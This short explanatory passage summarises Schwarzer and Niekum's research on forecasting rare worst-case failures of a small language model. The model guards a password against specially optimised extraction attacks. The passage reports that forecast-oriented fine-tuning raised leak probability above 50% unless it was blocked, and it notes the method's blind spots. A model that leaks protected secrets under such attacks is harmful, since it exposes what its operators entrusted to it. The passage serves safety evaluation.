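Schwarzer and Niekum keep the forecasting method and fine-tune the model so that its worst cases lie closer to the line used for the forecast. In one experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contained no attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The fine-tuning reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60.

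Such training can make the model more dangerous if its only goal is an accurate forecast. Without a safeguard, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum prevent this by blocking changes that would make the model riskier. Their training still needs examples of the rare attacks, and they tested the trained models only on the kinds of task used in training. Both the training and the forecast would miss any kind of catastrophe that nobody has thought to include.
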